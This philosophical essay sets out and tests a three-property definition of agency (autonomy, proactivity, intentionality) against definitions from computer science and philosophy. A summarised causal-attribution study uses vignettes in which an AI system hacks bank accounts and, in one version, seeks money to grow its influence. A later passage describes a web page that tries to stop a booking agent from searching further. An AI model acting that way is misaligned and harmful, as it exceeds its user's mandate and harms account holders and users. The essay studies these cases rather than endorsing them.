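# Defining agency by a short list of properties: autonomy, proactivity and intentionality in physical and software systems

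## What a definition of agency is for

An agent is a system that acts, and agency is what makes it an agent. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists all use these terms but differ on what counts as an agent. One way to define agency is to list a few general properties and count anything that has all of them as an agent. A minimal definition uses the fewest properties that still separate agents from everything else. One such definition lists autonomy, proactivity and intentionality.

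Thermostats, robot vacuum cleaners and programs that book flights have all been called agents. A robot vacuum cleaner crosses a floor, goes round the table legs and returns to its dock. It fits the definition of a physical agent in *Physical AI* (2026): a goal-directed, relatively autonomous unit that perceives physical conditions, acts through its body and adjusts to the effects. A program built on a language model receives a request for a trip to Lisbon, searches the airlines' sites and buys a ticket. This is close to what computer scientists now tend to mean by "agent"; *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agentic systems as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and at work in open environments. A thermostat switches a boiler on when the room gets too cold. Capgemini's *After the initial wave of generative AI*, a consultancy's guide to the vocabulary,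 counts a smart thermostat as a simple agent with no AI in it, but *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes the thermostat because it only reacts. The disagreement is about what the word "agent" should cover, not about how a thermostat works.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, granted that people building useful applications hardly need to agree on terminology, but they feared that without some discussion "agent" would become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse. The harm is easier to see now that benchmarks for AI agents test whatever features their makers had in mind, so a good score on one may mean little on another. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, lists decisions that a better understanding of agency might inform, including whether a particular machine-learning model is dangerously agentic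 and how to design systems that are not agents. It is hard to see how anyone could make either decision without some idea of what counts as an agent.

### The three properties

Autonomy means that a system's behaviour depends in part on its own state and that outside control does not fully determine it. For example, from the same patch of floor, a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock if its battery is low and keeps cleaning if its battery is full, with nobody steering it in either case. Likewise, the booking program picks its next search based on what it has already found and stored, without the traveller choosing the pages.

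A proactive system starts or changes a course of action without waiting for a present outside trigger. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) ties this to needs that arise inside the system, and describes proactive behaviour as keeping the agent able to go on reacting to the world. A physical example is a warehouse robot that recharges during a quiet hour without being told to. For software, Wooldridge and Jennings imagined a personal assistant program that learns by email that a conference has accepted its user's paper and starts looking up travel options without being asked. The email makes this example slightly less clear, since it is an outside event even if it is not an instruction. A clearer case would be a program that searches again for a cheaper fare because it finds from its own records that its last search is out of date.

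Intentionality is a philosophical term that covers more than doing something on purpose. In the weakest sense, a system has intentionality if its behaviour is directed at something, as a robot vacuum cleaner's movements are directed at a clean floor, or a booking program's searches at a seat on a particular flight. Stronger senses require the system to represent that outcome, or to have beliefs, desires and reasons.

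The examples come in pairs because the definition has to cover both physical systems, which act through matter and energy, and cyber systems, which act through software and networks. According to *Physical AI*, both may pursue goals, maintain internal state, use memory and revise their behaviour in response to feedback. They differ in where their actions first take effect. The booking program changes a record in an airline's database, and other systems bring about any later physical result, such as a person boarding a plane.

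### Where the list comes from

Two of the three entries come from Wooldridge and Jennings, who separated a weak notion of agency, which they thought relatively uncontentious, from a stronger one. On the weak notion an agent is a computer system, in hardware or more usually in software, with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without the direct intervention of humans or others, and has some kind of control over its actions and internal state;
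- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent-communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it does more than respond, and shows goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative.

They suggested picturing such an agent as a UNIX-like software process with these features. The stronger notion, which they associated mainly with AI researchers, keeps all four and adds concepts more usually applied to people: knowledge, belief, intention, obligation and, for a few researchers, emotion. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) still includes the 1995 paper in a collection of definitions of "agent".

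Intentionality comes from the philosophy of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, the word usually means the performance of intentional actions, though it also has a much broader sense in which agents are virtually everywhere. The usual sense goes back to Aristotle and Hume, and philosophers now associate it mostly with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson.

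No published definition seems to consist of exactly these three properties. The list combines autonomy and proactivity from computer science with intentionality, in the sense of directedness, from philosophy. The closest published grouping concerns human beings. *Psychology, Agency In*, an encyclopedia article, describes agency as the process of behaving with intentionality, and people who have it as self-organizing and proactive, among other things. Its standard is much stricter than anyone would apply to a vacuum cleaner. By its account, a driver who inadvertently runs a stop sign is not the agent of that event, because he did not intend it.

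A constructed list needs some defence, especially because other writers have, between them, merged every possible pair of its entries. A French paper on privacy in online teaching, *Protection de la vie privée à base d'agents dans un système d'e-learning* (2014), lists "intentionality or pro-activity" as one characteristic of agents. Wooldridge and Jennings had already combined goal-directedness and initiative in a single item. *Active Inference* (2026) treats autonomy and intentionality as interchangeable when describing an action, since an agent's independence of action traces back to its own intentions, beliefs and desires. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* attributes the move from reactive to proactive computation to autonomy. If any of these mergers were right, the list would have at most two entries.

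Two cases count against merging any two of the three properties. A chess program that computes only on its own turn works out its move by itself, and the move is directed at winning, but the program never starts anything until the opponent has moved. It has autonomy and intentionality without proactivity. A geyser erupts because of the state of its own water and heat, with no outside trigger at that moment, and the eruption is directed at nothing. It has autonomy and proactivity, at least on a loose reading, but lacks intentionality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a related separation for software, defining agency as the capacity to act intentionally and autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement. On these definitions, a program that runs calculations in the background can have high autonomy but less agency than a more closely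 supervised program.

### Conditions and counterexamples

Under the three-property definition, a system is an agent if and only if it is autonomous, it is proactive and its behaviour is directed at something. "If and only if" means that each property is necessary, so a system lacking any of them is not an agent, and that the three together are sufficient, so a system with all of them is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives everyday examples. Oxygen is necessary for human life but not sufficient, whereas birth within the sound of the Bow Bells is, by the traditional definition, both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

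A definition of this form can admit cases it should exclude (false positives) or exclude cases it should admit (false negatives). A single false positive shows that the conditions are not sufficient, and a single false negative shows that at least one of them is not necessary. Without intentionality, the list would admit the geyser, a false positive. The obvious repair is to restore intentionality or read the other properties more strictly. Because a stricter definition can only remove cases, any fix for false positives risks creating false negatives, and loosening the definition carries the reverse risk.

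The weak notion of 1995 shows the second kind of error. It requires social ability, so it excludes a vacuum cleaner that exchanges no messages. It also covers only computer systems, so it excludes a cat whether or not the cat has the four properties. That restriction was reasonable in a survey of computing, but *Agency from a causal perspective* counts bacteria, football teams and governments as agents, and the weak notion excludes all of them.

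A definition makes the first kind of error if it counts as an agent anything whose behaviour one can consistently describe in terms of beliefs and desires, the method of prediction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's observation that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. Most adults would find this absurd. The survey instead defines an agent as a system whose *simplest* consistent description requires beliefs and desires. This excludes the switch, because anyone who knows how it works has a shorter, mechanical description of it.

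### Reporting, stipulating and improving

Both kinds of error are defined using the word "should", so identifying them requires a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several sorts of definition, which are judged by different standards.

A descriptive definition reports how people use a word, so it is open to objection if it doesn't match that usage. It is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones either. The difference matters for agency because engineers keep building machines that were previously only possible, and a definition that classifies every existing machine correctly may fail on the next one. A worse problem for a purely descriptive approach is that people use "agent" in both a broad and a narrow sense. An accurate definition would record both, and a thermostat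 would still be an agent to some speakers and not to others.

A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a term and need not match earlier use. The encyclopedia's example is an invented word, "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can refute the claim that raimexes are rational, because the definition makes them so. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, stipulates modestly, using "agency" for a process and "agent" for a system capable of it. Stipulation helps keep terms straight, but we learn nothing about thermostats by simply declaring that they are agents.

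The remaining option is to improve a concept for a purpose, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. An explication keeps some central uses of a term and stipulates the rest. The standard example comes from set theory, where mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. They need only that two pairs are identical exactly when their first components match and their second components match, and the definition guarantees this. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which was never part of the ordinary idea. This doesn't matter for an explication, as long as the concept still serves its purpose.

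The three-property list makes most sense as an explication. It is false as a report of how people use the word "agent", since many use it in other ways. If it were only a stipulation, there would be no grounds for criticizing it and little reason to be interested in it.

### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap described the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides it into two steps. The first is to clarify the old concept informally, by choosing one sense of the word and listing cases where it clearly does or does not apply. Capgemini defines an agent as an entity that works on behalf of another, as an estate agent does. That sense excludes a bacterium, which works on behalf of nobody. Here, "agent" means a system that acts. People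 and cats clearly belong, rocks and light switches clearly do not, and the thermostat is in dispute. The second step is to give explicit rules for the new concept. Carnap had four criteria for judging the result. All are matters of degree, so a proposal has to meet them well enough, and several proposals may do so.

The new concept must first be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in its place where it matters, but the two need not cover exactly the same things. Carnap's example was the replacement of the everyday concept *fish* by a biological one, *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. Whales, which some everyday speakers had counted as fish, are not *piscis*, and biologists accepted this. A definition of agency may likewise exclude thermostats or include companies and still be similar enough, but a definition that excluded people would not be.

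The three properties, as stated so far, are weakest on exactness. Two observers could disagree about whether the same vacuum cleaner has "some kind of control" or is "taking the initiative". Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complain in *Defining Agency* that other definitions of agency rest on intuitive terms, and "autonomous" and "proactive" are also intuitive terms until someone provides rules for applying them.

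Fruitfulness, in Carnap's sense, means that the new concept figures in many laws or generalizations. For example, temperature, which replaced *warm* and *cold*, appears in the gas laws. Agency is unlikely to appear in comparable laws, but a definition of it could still be fruitful if it picked out systems that have something further in common. They might, for example, tend to find another route to the same outcome when the first is blocked, which anyone who tests or supervises them would want to know. Fruitfulness can conflict with similarity, since *piscis* is useful in biology partly because it departs from ordinary speech. It also depends on the theory that will use the concept, so a biologist and a safety evaluator could need different definitions of agency, and both definitions could be adequate.

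The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that simplicity decides between explications only after they have satisfied the other criteria. A list of three properties therefore has an advantage over, for example, the five dimensions Dung proposes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* only if it does about as well on similarity, exactness and fruitfulness.

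## Choosing which properties go on the list

Carnap's criteria help to judge a finished list of properties, but they offer no method for finding the properties. Writers on agents have compiled their lists in at least four ways: by generalising from examples, by counting how often publications name a property, by merging earlier lists and, recently, by having a language model summarise a collection of definitions. Any of these can produce a sensible list, but none involves checking whether a given property separates agents from anything else.

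### Generalising from examples

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions of "agent" then in use among computer scientists. They suspected that each had grown directly out of the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted the same of their own. Jose Brustoloni's 1991 definition requires action in the real world, which excludes all software. A team at Apple required a persistent software entity with a specific purpose, which excludes all robots. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser point out that this definition makes every program an agent if input counts as sensing and output counts as acting.

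They chose their own properties in a more orderly way. They took "agent" to mean one who acts, collected examples (people, most animals, some mobile robots, software agents and the simulated creatures of artificial life) and looked for what these have in common. They concluded that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. Programs that fail this definition mostly fail because they don't act over time or don't affect their later input. A payroll program is not an agent because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next, and it sits idle between runs. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might qualify.

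Franklin and Graesser accept that both a thermostat and a bacterium are agents under their definition, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". But they also list nine properties from the literature and claim that every agent, by their definition, has the first four: it is reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and temporally continuous. They explain "goal-oriented", which they also call "pro-active" and "purposeful", as not simply acting in response to the environment, but a thermostat does only that. Either a thermostat is not an agent, or the four properties require more than the definition does. The conflict seems to come from putting purpose and initiative under one heading. If the list separated them, one could say that a thermostat has a purpose of sorts but no initiative.

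The remaining five properties (communication, learning, mobility, flexibility and character) distinguish kinds of agent, such as a mobile agent or a learning agent. This is a good way to keep a list short, but the first four properties still depend on the starting examples. If none of those examples had been software, having a body would have looked essential.

### Counting, merging and summarising

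Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reduced more than 3,000 search results to 21 peer-reviewed works and tabulated the attributes each one gives to "agentic AI", a current name for systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Going by the names in their table, 16 works include goal complexity, 15 autonomy, 14 adaptability, 14 interaction with the environment, and 13 learning. Nine include workflow optimisation, and nine include coordination among several agents. One includes temporal coherence, which means functioning consistently over time with the help of memory.

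These totals measure how often people mention a property. Workflow optimisation has nine times as many mentions as temporal coherence, although an animal can be an agent without optimising workflows, and Franklin and Graesser made continuity over time a condition of being an agent. The 21 works are not independent, because several take their account of autonomy from Russell and Norvig. Raji and Bashir also removed 552 papers on physical devices such as vehicles and drones before counting, so a property peculiar to robots could not appear. They acknowledge that a reader must sometimes infer an unlisted attribute from a work as a whole, so another reader could reach different totals.

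Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, worked from theory instead and merged two earlier lists. Floridi and Sanders's list has interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Barandiaran and colleagues' list has individuality (the agent is distinct from its surroundings), interactional asymmetry (it can start an interaction itself) and normativity (goals or norms guide its behaviour). The merged list has interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. Wissuchek and Zschech left out individuality without explanation, so the list no longer indicates which thing must have the four properties. They also left out interactional asymmetry, presumably because they folded it into autonomy or interactivity, where they saw an overlap, so initiative no longer has its own entry.

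Normativity stays on the merged list, but its meaning changes. It is first defined as behaviour guided by goals. Wissuchek and Zschech then build a typology of eight dimensions with four levels each, in which "normative alignment" measures how far a system takes account of ethical, social or procedural norms. A system that works solely towards its functional goals gets the lowest level, which they label non-agentic, although under the original condition pursuing goals this way would have counted in its favour.

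They tested the typology on 43 systems, using OpenAI's Deep Research, a research tool built on a language model, to find and classify them. Systems were eligible if they met at least one of the four conditions. The test can therefore show whether the typology has a place for each system, but it cannot show that an agent needs all four conditions, because systems that met only one were eligible.

In *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, Malatji (2025) pasted 14 published definitions of an AI agent into ChatGPT 4.5 and asked for their common elements, differences and indispensable components, along with a single definition. The model defined an agent as an autonomous computational entity that perceives its environment, makes decisions, acts proactively towards goals and adapts through self-regulation and learning. It also listed five core characteristics: autonomy,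 perception of the environment, decision-making, goal-oriented action, and adaptability together with learning.

The output is fluent but misrepresents the input. Only one of the 14 definitions mentions learning. Two describe an agent as acting on behalf of a user or owner, which the synthesis leaves out. Another covers any system that generates text, images, audio or video, which describes generative AI and has no obvious bearing on agency. A careful person could have avoided these errors but would still have struggled to identify the "indispensable" components, because a collection of definitions shows how people have described agents, which doesn't establish what an agent could do without. Compiling properties from the literature also has no natural stopping point, and Malatji's own review, a page or so later, arrives at 17 core properties, including trustworthiness and explainability.

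### Removing one property at a time

A removal test involves taking one property off the list and looking for something that has all the others but is plainly not an agent. The property is needed if such a thing exists and redundant if not. A second test is to look for clear agents that lack the property. If there are any, requiring the property makes the definition too narrow.

If the list left out autonomy, a remotely piloted drone would count as an agent. It takes off when nothing around it has changed, abandons one search to begin another, and follows a particular car, so it would seem both proactive and intentional to a bystander. Requiring autonomy excludes the drone because the initiative and aims are the pilot's, and the pilot controls what it does.

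This case needs a generous reading, because the pilot's radio signal is itself a present outside trigger, and if it is counted, the drone was never proactive. A cleaner case is hard to construct. A system that starts something without an outside trigger must start it from some state of its own, and dependence on its own state is already half of autonomy. Autonomy mainly adds the other half, that nobody outside determines the behaviour, which makes the initiative and the aim the system's own.

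A mousetrap shows why proactivity belongs on the list. Hardly anyone would call it an agent, but of the three properties, only proactivity excludes it. Whether it snaps depends on whether its spring is cocked, nobody operates it at the time, and its movement is directed, in the weakest sense, at catching a mouse. It isn't proactive, because it does nothing until the mouse arrives. A thermostat would also qualify as an agent without the proactivity requirement. Many thermostats switch the boiler on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, and leave it as it is in between, so what they do depends on their own state as well as on the room. Nobody operates them from moment to moment, and their switching is directed at a temperature. But the thermostat is weaker evidence, because the test needs a clear non-agent, and Franklin and Graesser accept a thermostat as an agent. The drawback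 of requiring proactivity is that it also excludes a chess program that computes only on its own turn.

If the list leaves out intentionality, a decaying uranium atom counts as an agent. Its nucleus breaks up because of its own state, with no trigger at that moment and nobody in control, and the decay isn't directed at anything. The atom is a clearer example than the geyser, which needs heat from below. It is fair to object that the atom isn't proactive either, since decay is not a "course of action", but the most natural reason for denying that decay is an action is that it has no aim, and that reason relies on intentionality.

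A complaint from the mid-1990s was that defining an agent as anything capable of "autonomous rational action" makes a transistor an agent. It switches without human intervention, and if its aim is to pass current exactly when the voltage at its gate is high, it always achieves that aim. Rationality is easy to attribute when the observer may choose the aim to fit the behaviour, which was also the problem with Shoham's cooperative light switch. Weak intentionality is just as easy to attribute. The three-property list can therefore exclude the transistor only by requiring proactivity, which a transistor lacks because it acts only in response to input.

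### Properties that did not make the list

Social ability does not belong on the list because it wrongly excludes the vacuum cleaner that exchanges no messages, and it would keep out few things that are not agents. Franklin and Graesser ask what Wooldridge and Jennings would make of a payroll program with a graphical interface and a "decidedly primitive" communication language. Adding such a language could make the program count as social without making it any more of an agent.

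Learning fails as a requirement, which is surprising because it or adaptability appears in all three of the recent compilations. A robot vacuum cleaner with a fixed program learns nothing and still finds its way round the table. A more serious objection is that a person who could no longer learn would still be acting when she made a cup of tea, and a definition that excluded her would be too far from the ordinary concept. Requiring learning could even exclude the systems that inspired the requirement, since Timaite and Castelle note in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that the language models of the time had no facility for continual learning. Learning probably appears so often because the compilers drew on writing about recent AI, where people care about it for good practical reasons.

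Requiring a body works no better. If having a body means moving about in the physical world, as Brustoloni's definition suggests, the flight-booking program is not an agent, and the definition fails to cover both physical and cyber systems as intended. If running on hardware is enough, every running program has a body and the requirement excludes none of them.

Of the four, reactivity has the best claim to be added to the list. On a weak reading, a lawn sprinkler on a timer has autonomy, proactivity and intentionality. Its behaviour depends on its own clock, it starts at six in the morning without an outside trigger, and its watering is directed at the lawn. But it doesn't sense rain, so it waters when it is raining. Requiring a response to sensed changes would exclude the sprinkler, and it is hard to think of a clear agent that this would also exclude, apart from special cases such as Franklin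 and Graesser's example of a robot with only visual sensors in a place without light. They conclude that the robot is not an agent there, because a system is an agent only relative to an environment.

Another way to deal with the sprinkler is to read intentionality more strictly. If being directed at an outcome means that a system changes its methods when circumstances change, so that the same outcome still comes about, then the system has to register the change. Intentionality would then already include some reactivity, and a separate entry would be redundant. *Active Inference* gives another reason to hesitate over a separate entry, which is that in a system fully embedded in its surroundings, the line between reactivity and proactivity may be partly an interpretation that observers add to understand organisms. Whether reactivity belongs on the list therefore depends on the sense of intentionality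 used, and the weakest sense does seem to need reactivity listed separately.

Franklin and Graesser also require that a system's actions affect what it senses later. They consider a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. The program would pass a weak version of the three-property test, because it starts without an outside trigger and works towards paying the staff, but the feedback requirement excludes it. The stricter kind of directedness would also exclude it if the program simply stops when the bank rejects a transfer. If it looked for another way to pay, the case for calling it an agent would be much stronger.

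### Whether autonomy and intentionality are one property

*Active Inference* proposes a different set of properties, intentionality, rationality and explainability, which it derives from Donald Davidson's view of action. For Davidson, an agent acts for reasons, which means that its beliefs and desires cause its actions and the actions make sense given those beliefs and desires. For example, someone might turn on the light to get to the fridge because she wants to eat and believes the fridge is in the kitchen. She acts for reasons, and another person can explain what she did. A system is intentional if it grounds its actions in its own mental states, rational if its decisions follow from its understanding of the world, and explainable if an observer can trace its actions to those states and that understanding.

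*Active Inference* merges autonomy with intentionality, so autonomy is not a separate property in the trio. Two examples support this. As cars move up the standard scale of driving automation, from level 0 to level 5, intentional decisions pass from the driver to the car. When someone acts on another person's behalf, the action is not fully autonomous because it conforms to the other person's mental states.

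The second example is evidence against the claim it was meant to support, that intentionality and autonomy are interchangeable. A courier who delivers a parcel for a customer means to deliver it and plans the route from his own beliefs about the traffic. His action is fully intentional even if it is less than fully autonomous because the aim came from the customer. The two properties differ more widely when intentionality is taken in the weak sense, since the piloted drone then has direction without autonomy and the uranium atom has a kind of autonomy but no direction. The claim is most plausible if intentionality already means acting on beliefs and desires that are the system's own, because "own" implies autonomy.

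The replacements do badly under the removal test. If explainability requires an observer who can follow the system's workings, a system would stop being an agent when its maker encrypted its internal states, even though its behaviour had not changed. If it requires only that mental states cause the action, intentionality already covers it. Rationality has a similar problem. It cannot distinguish between the models that *Active Inference* describes, which choose actions by minimising a quantity called expected free energy, because they all meet it by construction. Their rationality is "guaranteed given the agent's generative model", and odd behaviour comes from mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences.

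*Active Inference* also offers a way to put a number on agency, using a quantity called empowerment. This is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that a choice of action can carry about the next observation:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

Here A is the action, O is the observation that follows, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions. If n actions lead to n outcomes that the agent can tell apart with certainty, empowerment is log₂ n.

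The worked example is a simulated T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other a shock, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. At the start, left and right offer the same prospects, so the agent has two distinguishable options and an empowerment of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave, so its actions make no difference and its empowerment is 0. If it visits the cue first, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. *Active Inference* treats these three cases as intermediate, low and high agency, respectively.

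The same agent, with the same preferences, receives all three scores. The scores differ because of how much the agent knows and how much it can do from its position. Franklin and Graesser observe, in a different context, that a person in jail has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous. Empowerment seems to be a reasonable measure of an agent's control over its situation. It does not measure intentionality, rationality or explainability, so the maze gives no reason to prefer those three properties.

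### Whether agency is a property at all

Timaite and Castelle presented a more radical objection at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which would count against every list so far. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, in social interaction, rather than something a system has. The attribution can change with the observer and the setting. Some of their evidence comes from grammar. In certain languages, the word for "boy" takes one form in "the boy threw the rock" and another in "the boy fell", and studies of Samoan have used such markings as clues to whom speakers perceive as agents.

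In 1997, Jeffrey Bradshaw distinguished between descriptive and ascriptive accounts of agency in computing. Descriptive accounts list an agent's attributes. On ascriptive accounts, agency depends on the observer, so one person may consider a system an intelligent agent when another does not. Most researchers preferred descriptive accounts, and the three-property list is an example.

To show what descriptive accounts leave out, Timaite and Castelle use a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame for an action, being entitled to perform it, and being obliged to. Timaite and Castelle scored six definitions from the mid-1990s on these elements,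 including those by Franklin and Graesser and by Wooldridge and Jennings. All six include control and composition. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's, which treats autonomy as a social notion, includes anticipation. It is also the only one to include any element of accountability, in its case obligation.

Timaite and Castelle call the definitions of that period incoherent if one takes relational accountability as fundamental to agency. Someone who does not take it as fundamental will read the same grid as showing that five of the six definitions are about flexibility and leave accountability to others. Flexibility also consists of capacities that a system or group of systems either has or lacks, so the scheme meant to replace properties itself includes properties.

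California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate, which Timaite and Castelle describe as the social licensing of agency. Withdrawing a licence changes the car's public standing but not its ability to brake for a pedestrian, and a definition of a system that acts is concerned with that ability. The relational view also has trouble explaining error. A bystander who mistakes the piloted drone for a self-directed machine and then meets the pilot will say that she was wrong about the drone. If agency were only attribution, there would have been nothing for her to be wrong about. Defenders can answer that a community corrects its members' attributions of agency, as it does with ownership, which is real without being a physical feature of the thing owned. That answer works well for responsibility but is harder to apply to bacteria, which swam towards food long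 before any community existed to grant them a status.

They also worry that companies will encourage the public to see AI models as agents because blame can then fall on the model. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it seems to favour keeping agency and accountability separate. If "agent" means only a system with three stated properties, calling a product an agent does not excuse its maker. Timaite and Castelle's account is a better guide than the list for deciding who is accountable for harm a product causes. For instance, they ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return. This is a fair test of whether people treat it as a partner with obligations, but it doesn't test whether the agent acts.

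### How people judge more and less autonomous systems

On the relational view, experiments can study agency by testing when people start to treat a machine as an agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes close to testing this. Participants from the UK and the US, all with English as a first language, read a short story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the outcome and how much each was to blame, among other things.

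In their second study, Carro and Lagnado varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the method. Each participant read one of three versions. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the second, the user asks only for money and the AI decides to hack. In the third, the AI also sets the goal, having worked out that money would increase its influence in society. They report recruiting 159 people, although the group sizes they give (54, 56 and 52) add up to 162. The mean ratings were as follows.

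| Who chose | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants shifted responsibility from the user to the AI once the AI chose the means. Letting it also choose the goal made no significant difference to how far they thought it had caused the outcome, though choosing the goal might seem the larger step towards agency.

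None of this shows much about the word "agent", because Carro and Lagnado did not ask whether the AI was one. They call their conditions low, medium and high agency, but explain that they use "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because they varied only the autonomy part of agency. Something can be rated highly as a cause without being an agent, since storms and faulty brakes also cause harm. Blame is better evidence, but people may blame a machine as a way of blaming the company behind it. The study also used only one kind of story, about a crime, and the version in which the AI chose its own goal also gave it a wish for power.

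The results don't settle the dispute with Timaite and Castelle either. Participants' judgements followed the properties the system was described as having, as someone who thinks of agency as a property would expect. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in a further study, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even where both had performed the same action. Their judgements of the AI therefore depended on the fact that it was an AI as well as on what it did.

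## Making autonomy precise

A robot vacuum cleaner steers itself round the furniture, but it may clean only on the days its owner has set, and it depends on its manufacturer for its program and on the mains for its power. Calling it autonomous is vague unless we specify from whom or what, and in what respect. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) treated autonomy as a relation. A system can be autonomous from its environment, meaning that present stimuli do not dictate what it does, or from other agents. He also distinguished executive autonomy, roughly the freedom to choose means, from motivational autonomy, the freedom to choose goals. The flight-booking program has considerable executive autonomy from the traveller, since it decides which sites to search and in what order, but little motivational autonomy, because the traveller chose to go to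 Lisbon.

*Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory* calls a system autonomous only if it generates its own goals from motivations. Other agents adopt their goals from someone else, so some agent must first generate the goals that others adopt. In this sense, the booking program could be an agent but not an autonomous one, and a definition that made this kind of autonomy a condition of agency would exclude it. The three-property definition requires less, and executive autonomy can be enough.

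### Four meanings of "autonomous"

Writers on agents use "autonomy" in at least four senses, not counting legal and political ones. In engineering, it most often means running without a user's intervention, as a lawn sprinkler on a timer can do all summer. This sense concerns what people have to do while the system operates and implies very little about what goes on inside it.

Castelfranchi was more interested in whether an agent controls its own internal state, particularly its beliefs and goals. An agent with this control accepts a new belief on grounds such as relevance and credibility, so nobody can change its beliefs by promises or threats. A bribe may get someone to say that it is raining, but not to believe it. The agent is also selective about goals, adopting another's only out of self-interest. Suppose an airline claims on its web page to offer the lowest fare anywhere and tells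 visitors to stop searching. A booking program that checks the claim elsewhere has some control over its beliefs, while one that stores whatever it reads has none, although both run without the traveller's help. Requiring such control for agency would nearly merge autonomy with intentionality, because only a system with beliefs and goals can control them.

Russell and Norvig's textbook ties autonomy to experience. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it has perceived. A vacuum cleaner that has learned where crumbs collect is more autonomous, in this sense, than one that follows a factory-set route, even if both run without their owners' help. This definition works well for describing degrees of autonomy, but making it a requirement for agency would bring back the requirement that agents learn, which wrongly excludes some clear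 agents.

In theoretical biology, an autonomous system is one that produces and maintains itself. *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) starts from autopoiesis, the circular process in which a system's parts produce the system that produces them. A yeast cell, for example, builds and repairs its own membrane, but a vacuum cleaner does not make its own parts.

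A system can easily be autonomous in one of these senses and not in another. A patient in intensive care maintains her own tissues but cannot safely go an hour without attention, whereas the sprinkler can run unattended but does not maintain itself. When two people disagree about whether a robot is autonomous, they may be using the word in different senses, which is worth checking before they examine the robot.

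### Grading autonomy by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses a five-level scale for how much a program runs without a user, and names each level after what the user does. In its running example, a user asks a program to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out. The program has the same language model, tools and computer at every level.

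- Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the program suggests search terms, summarises reports or completes code when wanted.
- Collaborator: the user and the program divide the work between them, and the user can edit the program's output or take over a task.
- Consultant: the program leads and asks for advice on its plan and sources. The user can comment or request changes but may have no way to take control.
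- Approver: the program turns to the user only when it cannot proceed alone, for example because it needs a password or a signature on a consequential action.
- Observer: the program produces the whole report. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

Only the terms of the interaction change, so the essay concludes that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from the program's capability. The essay also separates autonomy from agency, so giving the program a new tool can increase its agency, while making it ask before using the tool reduces its autonomy.

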